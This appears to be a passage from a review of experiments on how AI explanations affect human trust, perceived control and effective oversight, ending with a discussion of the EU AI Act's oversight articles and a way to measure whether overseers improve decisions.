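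The app was a mock-up that recommended the same meals to everyone and offered two alternatives to each. One group saw no explanations. A second read empty explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read that the algorithm used the details to work out calories and nutritional needs, and saw how certain the system was of a recommendation.

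| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Of these, agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Median answer, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On the other four statements about trust, the median was 4 with either kind of explanation and mostly 3 with no explanation. Eiband and colleagues concluded from this that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But real explanations did better on the statement in the table, which is the most direct of the five.

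All ten people without explanations said they had avoided the salad because the mother disliked it. People chose it equally often after reading empty explanations and real ones, four in each group, but gave different reasons. The four with empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. The four with real explanations pointed to the system's high certainty.

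Of the 20 people given either kind of explanation, 8 chose the salad, compared with none of the 10 given no explanation. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. This is fair evidence that having some explanation mattered, but not that the two kinds are equally persuasive. Although 4 of 10 people chose the salad in both explanation groups, the true difference between the groups could be as large as 37 percentage points in either direction. If there were no true difference, a study would need about 185 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 15 points. Eiband and colleagues were aware of the problem of small groups and reported their results without any statistical tests.

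The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The second half of that sentence is a placebo, but the first half makes a claim about the mother's concern, whether avoiding salad would affect her result. Three of the people who turned the salad down mentioned the promise of a better result with it. Some of the difference between 0 and 4 may therefore come from content.

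### Explanations that make people think less of a system

Two experiments from the same year found that a nonsensical explanation can be worse than no explanation, which suggests that the content of an explanation matters, not only its presence.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, first alone and then with the verdicts of one of three programs, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Some participants saw only the verdicts. Others also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either those that had mattered most to the program or words picked at random. After exclusions, 286 people remained, about 32 in each of the nine groups.

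The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire.

| Program's accuracy | No highlights | Truthful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The program's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did, and no kind of highlight raised trust. With the program of middling accuracy, random highlights significantly lowered trust, but truthful ones didn't. People who saw random highlights with that program were also the most likely to correct an answer against its advice. They did so in 19% of the cases where this was possible, compared with 9% for people who saw truthful highlights and 5% for those who saw none.

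The random words carried some information, because four words out of about 15 will sometimes include the offensive one. Given only those four words, the programs produced their original classification 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A less informative placebo might have lowered trust further.

With the most accurate program, what people did differed from what they said. Those who saw truthful highlights switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases, against 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. This suggests that content matters, but in an unwelcome way, since truthful highlights misled people most often. However, the program made so few errors that each person had only about one chance to be misled, so the percentages are very rough. With the moderately accurate program, the three rates were almost the same (11% to 13%).

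Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated program that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. A third of the students saw only the labels, a third also saw red boxes around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, and the rest saw the labels with boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The students then predicted whether the program would get each of 50 new photographs right.

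Students who had seen the uninformative boxes expected significantly more mistakes than the other students did, whether the program they had watched was right 95% or 70% of the time. The sensible boxes did not measurably raise students' ratings of the program compared with the labels alone.

Nourani and colleagues describe the low estimates as a failure to judge the program's accuracy. This is a little unfair to the students, because a program that recognises cats by the grass behind them may well fail on new photographs, as the model that called every animal on snow a wolf would have. The researchers also note that a box around the grass makes no sense to a person but could faithfully show what a program used. Users who prefer explanations that look sensible may therefore trust a program more when its explanations hide its faults than when they reveal them.

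Participants in the cat-and-dog experiment didn't have to decide whether to follow advice, because anyone can tell a cat from a dog. People may be much less critical when they can't easily judge the answer or the reason for it. Even the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey rated deliberately scrambled charts about as reasonable as correct ones.

### Empty explanations in the classroom and in a pension task

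An empty explanation is a better test of the effect of an explanation's presence alone than random highlights are, because random highlights still give people bad content.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, tested explanations on 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 who used a website that recommended maths exercises. For 12 pupils, the site explained that the exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need, and showed a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another 12 were told only that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The other 13 saw the recommendation with no explanation.

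Pupils who saw real explanations gave higher trust scores than those who saw empty explanations or none, when the score averaged several qualities, including how competent and transparent the site seemed. On a single question about trust, real explanations did not produce higher ratings than either alternative, and ratings were if anything higher with empty explanations than with real ones. Empty explanations did not significantly change any of the trust ratings compared with no explanation.

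However, pupils with either kind of explanation accepted more of the recommended exercises than pupils with none (p = 0.007 for real explanations and 0.039 for empty ones). The result for empty explanations is fragile because it comes from a one-sided test on 25 pupils, with no correction for the many other comparisons. It does resemble the photocopier result for small favours, since a pupil loses very little by trying the wrong maths exercise.

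Pupils also reacted differently to the empty explanation. One complained that the site "just says calculated by the algorithm". Another reasoned that the algorithm should be trusted because it had recommended the exercise. Two pupils who had seen no explanation thought they had received one.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger test, with 63 people in each of three groups. Participants chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension, based on each person's lifespan, marital status and benefit level. They practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. One group also read an explanation that taught them something about how to choose, one read an explanation with no new information, and one read no explanation. Everyone then did ten more cases without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

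People who had read the informative explanations made smaller errors in the test than those given the empty ones (p = 0.0025), and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. People learned nothing measurable from the empty explanations, but participants rated the two kinds as about equally satisfying. A small difference in satisfaction could go undetected in groups of this size, but a designer who asked only whether users liked the explanations would probably have missed the difference in what they learned.

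The experiment measured learning and gave participants no option of following bad advice. Shymanski and colleagues also review earlier studies of empty explanations, which had varied results. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with a classifier considerably more when given an empty explanation than when given none. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had written them.

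### Made-up and shuffled reasons

A made-up reason can be more convincing than an empty one because it seems to have content. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge from the lyrics and a 20-second clip whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants could change their answers after seeing the verdicts of a supposed AI, which the researchers had set to be right half the time. For half the group, the researchers picked a line of each song at random and had ChatGPT explain why that line pointed to first or last place.

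With or without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it contradicted them. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. People with explanations nevertheless reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. None of these differences was significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire.

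Participants also didn't recognize that the explanations were unfaithful. None remarked that some of the texts praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, which an AI that had read only the lyrics could not have known about. Of the 23 who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. The study had no group with faithful explanations, so we can't tell whether people would have responded to those differently.

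In medicine, where users know the subject, bad content seems to do more damage. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight hospital doctors chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then after seeing a system's recommended dose, then after also seeing the facts behind it, with at least a week between stages. Their average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89, though the last improvement was not significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49, so the explanations added at least as much confidence as the recommended dose had.

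For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations with faulty ones without warning the doctors. They shuffled the facts and their supposed effects, so that high blood sugar might appear as a reason to lower the dose, and checked that none of the new explanations made medical sense. Explanations then helped less, and for some doctors they did harm. The four junior doctors, with one to three years' experience, were the most vulnerable.

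Shuffled explanations helped doctors less than real ones, which suggests that content matters. But He, Ying and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so the score can't show whether shuffled explanations made doctors overconfident. A lower score could mean that doctors noticed something was wrong and became less sure, which would be healthy, or that they chose worse doses and felt confident about them.

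### What to compare an explanation with

A study that compares explained advice with advice alone measures the combined effect of an explanation's presence and its content. That is enough for a hospital that only needs to decide whether to show explanations. A researcher who claims that people benefited from the content also needs a comparison group that gets an empty explanation, for the same reason that drug trials give some patients a placebo.

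A good empty explanation is hard to write. It should be about as long as the real one and look similar, but it shouldn't make a claim, as the diet app's did. It also shouldn't be so obviously empty that it annoys people. Of the three groups, the pupils who read that an algorithm had calculated their exercise gave the site the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. If an empty explanation makes a system look worse, the real one will seem better by contrast, and researchers will overestimate the effect of its content.

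The fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* used nearly this design, because its comparison group read a sentence that only restated the system's output. The content of the text made no visible difference to confidence. But because every group read some text, the experiment could not show whether the presence of text had raised confidence in all of them.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both old models by now, judged a program's forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations raised the models' stated confidence without making their judgements more accurate. A comparison with placebic explanations, which give no real information, indicated that the rise came from the presence of a text and not from its content. Human readers may well behave differently.

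Believing that an AI is helping can also change how people judge their own performance. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them. In the first experiment, with 255 people after exclusions, those who thought the puzzles would respond to their mistakes expected to do better than those who expected no help, and rated their performance higher afterwards. A more elaborate story, in which the AI read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam, had no significant effect.

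In a second experiment, 100 people each worked with and without the supposed webcam system. This time they rated their performance higher with it, but the sham AI did not significantly change the number of mistakes in either experiment. Kosch and colleagues also cite research in which control settings that did nothing raised users' satisfaction.

Belief in the AI affects people whether or not its advice comes with an explanation, so comparing the two groups should mostly cancel out that effect. Some of it will remain if the explanation makes the system sound cleverer, as a mention of "the algorithm" might. An empty explanation that mentions the algorithm in the same way controls for this too. But Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library for research on how people use technology and found only 27 studies that dealt with placebo effects, of which four used a placebo as a control.

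## Feeling in control of a system without having control

Someone who believes that an AI is adapting to them may also believe that they control it. The 2016 warning also covered the possibility that explanations make users feel in control of a system when they are not.

Perceived control is a user's belief that their actions change what a system does, while actual control is how much those actions change it. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a timer may have perceived control but has no actual control. A tenant who doesn't know they can reprogram the heating has actual control without perceiving it. Researchers can measure perceived control with a questionnaire, but to measure actual control they have to compare what the system does when the user acts with what it would have done otherwise.

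People can feel more in control of a system than they are when a setting they can adjust has little or no effect. An explanation might also make them feel this way if it makes intervening seem unnecessary, so that they never test how much they could change.

### Lottery tickets

Ellen Langer, the psychologist who also ran the photocopier experiment, introduced the idea of an illusion of control. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), she defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would become overconfident in a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as competition or choice.

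Clark and Wohl (2021) describe the best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets that were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and 26 received one from the experimenter. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let people name their price. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

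People might have set a high price because they liked the player on the card or worried about how they would feel if they sold the winning ticket, not because they thought they were more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the effect of choice more directly in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually made that outcome more likely. The classic example of the illusion may therefore not involve a mistake about odds.

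Langer's definition is also narrower than the worry about software, because it concerns a person's chance of success. A user can wrongly believe that they control a program without expecting to win anything.

### Settings that don't work

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied that kind of belief in *The illusion of control* (2018). (Michelle Vaccaro, who led the meta-analyses described earlier, is a different researcher.) They ran an interview study and an online study using a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity. The slider worked in one version and showed posts at random in another.

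People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider to control it, whether or not the slider worked. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. People often blamed themselves when the posts were not what they had expected. They also came up with reasons why a post that didn't seem to fit the setting actually did.

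The effect seems to be weaker outside the laboratory. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied how people used the settings on real social media and found little effect on satisfaction. People often relied on their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

Hsu and colleagues, including some of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 762 people from a random sample of American adults. Each person browsed a feed for 60 seconds with either no setting, a working slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. This time, the largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

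One reason for the small difference is that only 28% of the people given the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of a high score for feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The estimate for the working slider was slightly smaller, and the two uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that people felt less in control of a feed when the slider was fake. But people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have been more inclined to feel in control anyway.

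Hsu and colleagues think the 2018 effect may have been larger because that study showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even a fake one, brought up new posts. People may have been pleased to have more to read, which would be a real benefit and not a placebo effect. In the 2025 study, participants could get more posts by scrolling.

In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone identical posts from a fictional platform, but offered half of them a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, even though the filter didn't change what they saw. However, people who turned it on rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had never had the choice. They may have expected a cleaner feed and noticed the posts the filter should have removed.

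Being satisfied with a useless slider is fairly harmless, but people who feel in control may also take risks they would otherwise avoid. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people who had finer control over who could see their information chose to share more of it. They also cite Facebook's "Friends Only" setting, which still let the company pass data to apps that a user's friends had installed. Facebook later agreed to a $5 billion settlement.

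Giving people real influence over a system doesn't always improve their opinion of it either. Vaccaro (2020) reports in *Configuration and control in social media systems* that letting users appeal content removals did not make the process seem fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, although users had called for humans to review such decisions.

### Small adjustments to a forecast

People can be about as satisfied with a little real control over a system as with a lot. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for ways to persuade people to use forecasting models. These models usually forecast more accurately than people do, but people tend to abandon them after seeing them make mistakes.

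In the first of their three studies, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real school students on a maths test. They knew nine facts about each student. They also knew that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group could use the model only if they accepted all its predictions unchanged. A second group could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students. A fourth group saw the model's predictions and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

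People were considerably more willing to use the model when they could make limited changes to its predictions than when they had to accept them unchanged, and they predicted better as a result. In the second study, the size of the permitted change had little effect on how many people chose the model. In the third, people were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones. Those who could adjust the model's predictions were also more likely to believe it predicted better than they did.

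This was probably not an illusion of control, because participants knew the limits. In the first study they had to type out a sentence describing what they could change. The adjustments could also substantially affect their pay. Participants earned up to $5 depending on their average error, and the model's average error of 17.5 percentiles would have earned $2. Adjusting every prediction by 10 percentiles could have raised that to $4 or reduced it to nothing.

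The experiments show that satisfaction is a poor measure of how much control people have. A designer who asked users only whether they were happy with the process would have learned almost nothing about how much those users could change.

People in a supplementary study also preferred to use a non-expert earlier participant's predictions when they could modify them, so the ability to make changes appeals to people even without a good model. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants benefited because the model was good, but a company might use the same small concession to get people to accept a bad one.

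### Explanations that discourage fiddling

Smart heating systems automatically control when a home is heated. Users can usually override the settings, so they have actual control, but an explanation may persuade them not to use it.

Skrebe and Stumpf (2017), in *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, took 14 people through five imaginary situations with a smart heating system. The system used a heat pump that could switch between electricity and gas, and it avoided heating when demand on the energy network was high. In each situation, a researcher and the participant sketched what the app would show, including a reason for the system's behaviour, and the participant described what they would do next.

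Six of the 14 people felt no need to intervene when the system delayed the heating because of high demand but offered a rebate. Seven wanted to overrule it when it switched the heating off and warned that repeated overrides would cost them their £5 rebate. All 14 were content for it to heat the home early to avoid a busy period, once they understood the benefits. But when they imagined waking at 5 a.m. in a warm room and were told that the system needed two hours to reach the morning temperature, nine tried to stop the early heating by lowering the target temperature.

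Skrebe and Stumpf concluded that appropriate explanations can dissuade people from overriding the system. One participant told them, "Everything can be forgiven if you have received an explanation." When an explanation didn't justify what the system had done, some participants were annoyed, and one felt threatened and punished.

The situations differed in comfort and money as well as in the reasons given, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations mattered. A £5 rebate is an incentive even without an explanation. The participants also weren't cold, and people may be more patient with a hypothetical heating delay than with a real one at home.

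These users could override the system in every situation, and the explanations didn't change that. But to use an override well, people have to know when the system is wrong. Someone who accepts a misleading explanation for a cold house can still override the system but no longer sees a reason to do so.

In a follow-up experiment, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues used finished screens instead of sketches (*Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, 2018). They assigned 60 people to four groups of 15, which saw no explanation, a text explanation, a graph, or both the text and the graph. Everyone went through five simulated situations.

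The researchers said they wanted to stop users from "fiddling" with the system. They cited the 2015 study of clinicians as evidence that explanations sometimes work as persuasive arguments and can deter people from correcting a system. They hoped to use this effect in home heating, although Bussone and colleagues had treated it as a danger in diagnosis.

The explanations, especially the written ones, improved people's understanding of the system when they described it in their own words. They didn't significantly change how well people felt they understood it and had no effect on trust. With 15 people in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences between groups, of about one standard deviation.

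People who felt they understood the system trusted it more (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean both ratings put people in the same order). The understanding they demonstrated was less strongly linked to trust. A feeling of understanding may lead to trust, but people who trust a system may also assume that they understand it.

The researchers did not measure perceived control, because they couldn't realistically simulate a room warming up after someone changed a setting. They also didn't report how often people would have intervened. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations made people intervene less or feel more in control.

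### Whether persuasion is acceptable when little is at stake

Stumpf (2019) defends explanations of this kind in *Horses For Courses*, calling them "persuasive engagement". Their main goals are trust and satisfaction, while understanding is secondary, and Stumpf recommends them for low-risk everyday systems. They should be short, list the facts the system used, and give a reason that the intended users will find agreeable.

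To explain early heating, the app displayed a message that users would be comfortable in the morning and, when it applied, that electricity was cheaper at that time. It listed the facts behind the decision, such as the indoor and outdoor temperatures and how well the home held heat. Users could open a graph of the actual values, or go straight to the heating schedule and change it.

This seems a sensible way to explain a thermostat, because a bad decision usually just wastes a little money or makes the house slightly uncomfortable, and few people want to study how their heating works. People also sometimes make things worse by intervening. Two of the 14 people in the earlier study said they would turn the temperature up as far as possible, which suggests they thought this would warm the house faster.

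But a designer who chooses reasons because people like them can find an agreeable reason for almost any decision, including one that doesn't serve the user. The heating project's funders were energy network companies, which benefit when households use less power at busy times. Customers may also benefit through lower bills. If these interests conflict, an explanation that mentions only comfort would hide the conflict from customers who might object. One of the 14 participants complained of not getting the "full story".

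The risk also varies between homes. A healthy adult may hardly notice a two-hour heating delay that could make a frail person ill. If designers aim mainly for trust, they will count an explanation as a success even when it reassures people about a faulty system.

Stumpf accepts that researchers still need to find out where persuasive engagement should give way to fuller explanations. A useful test would plant a fault, such as a sensor that reads four degrees too high, and compare how many people intervene with and without the explanation. If the explanation reduces needless changes but people still notice the fault, the case for it is strong. If they also stop correcting the fault, the explanation has the same problem as those that persuade people to accept wrong answers.

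### Faults that users can see but not fix

Explanations can also make people more aware that they lack control. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), asked 180 people to imagine that their boss's emails needed sorting into hockey and baseball. Each person watched a model sort 20 emails, 15 of them correctly. Half saw the three words that most influenced each decision. Some people could give no feedback, some could give the correct label, and some could indicate which words should have mattered.

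The table shows the percentage who agreed that they would feel frustrated if they used the model.

| | No feedback | Correct the label | Suggest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations increased frustration and feedback reduced it. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were the most frustrated, as the researchers had expected. But explanations raised frustration by at least 23 percentage points whether or not people could give feedback, and the increase wasn't significantly larger when they couldn't. (The paper reports p = 0.094 for this interaction, but its test statistic gives about 0.94.) People's comments suggest that they were frustrated mainly because the explanations exposed how poor the model was.

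Participants' feedback gave them no control over the model during the experiment. The researchers told them that the model would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, but didn't update it until the study was over. So people felt less frustrated only because they had been able to respond and expected the model to improve. When the researchers later applied the feedback, it did improve the model, raising its accuracy from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words.

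Many people expected the model to improve even though they had given it no feedback. Of the 60 who couldn't give any, 53% thought the model would now correctly sort an email it had got wrong earlier. One expected that "it would take what it did wrong, learn from it". Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. This mistake could matter in practice, because someone who expects a system to correct itself has less reason to report its errors.

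The researchers suspected that explanations would encourage this belief, because a person who can explain a mistake can usually learn from it. They found no significant effect. Among people without feedback, the belief was less common with explanations (43%) than without them (63%), though each figure comes from only about 30 people.

A second experiment tested another 180 people with a model that got 18 of the 20 emails right. People were much less frustrated, and neither seeing explanations nor giving feedback changed their frustration significantly. They still wanted to be able to give feedback. But asking them to suggest words without showing them the model's own words lowered their trust, compared with people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations.

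With the weak model, explanations lowered people's trust and made them less willing to use it, which is roughly the opposite of giving them a false sense of control. However, Smith-Renner and colleagues didn't ask how much control people felt they had. Hsu and colleagues did ask, but they showed no explanations of how the feed worked. So none of these experiments directly tests the 2016 claim.

A direct test would need four groups of people. Two groups would have an override that works, and two would have one that does nothing. In each pair, one group would also see explanations. Everyone would rate how much control they felt they had. If explanations raised the ratings even when the override did nothing, they would be creating a false sense of control. If they raised the ratings only when the override worked, they would be helping people notice the control they had.

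### Whether a human overseer has real control

If an official who checks a program's decisions about benefit claims feels in control but isn't, the claimants suffer the consequences. The official may also take the blame for decisions that nobody in that position could have improved, just as users of the fake slider blamed themselves for what it showed them.

To have real control, an overseer must be able to recognise a wrong decision and have the time and authority to change it, and the change must take effect. An explanation can help the overseer recognise a mistake, but it gives them no extra authority and usually takes time to read. It may not even help them spot mistakes. In the experiment on early-stage inventions, people who read GPT-4's reasons made fewer justified overrides.

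The European Union's 2024 AI Act deals with these conditions in separate articles. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

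Article 86 lets a person who is significantly harmed by a decision ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a rejected applicant challenge the result, but it doesn't let the applicant change it, and it doesn't help the overseer before the decision is made.

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone Articles 14 and 26. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. The European Commission's proposal for the delay did not change the date for Article 86. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the right to an explanation may have little practical effect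 before December 2027.

Article 14 sets no numerical test of whether overseers make a difference. An organisation could start by recording the system's output and the final decision in every case. The system's output shows what would have happened without the overseer, so any difference between the two is the overseer's doing. If the decision is a yes or no and someone later establishes the right answer, the effect on accuracy is

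$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,c - p\,f,$$

where $p$ is the share of the system's decisions that are right, $c$ is the share of its wrong decisions that the overseer reverses, and $f$ is the share of its right decisions that the overseer reverses.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. One overseer reverses 40 of the 100 wrong decisions and 45 of the 900 right ones, changing 85 outcomes and leaving 5 more claims wrongly decided than the system would have. Another reverses 30 wrong decisions and 9 right ones, changing 39 outcomes and leaving 21 fewer claims wrongly decided. The first overseer has more influence and would probably feel more in control, even though the second does more good.

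Experienced professionals can make outcomes worse on balance when they work with a system. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment were less accurate than the system would have been alone.

The right answer is often hard to establish. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, so its records can't show whether an overseer was right to let a rejection stand. Organisations can partly solve this by mixing in old cases that have known answers and deliberately wrong recommendations, then counting how many of the errors overseers catch. If they show explanations with a random half of these cases, they can also test whether the explanations help.

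The overseers could also estimate how many of the planted mistakes they had caught. An overseer who guesses 80% but caught 30% has a false sense of control, and comparing the two halves would show whether explanations make it worse. The organisation would need to make the planted mistakes resemble real ones and include them unmarked in ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested usually check more carefully.
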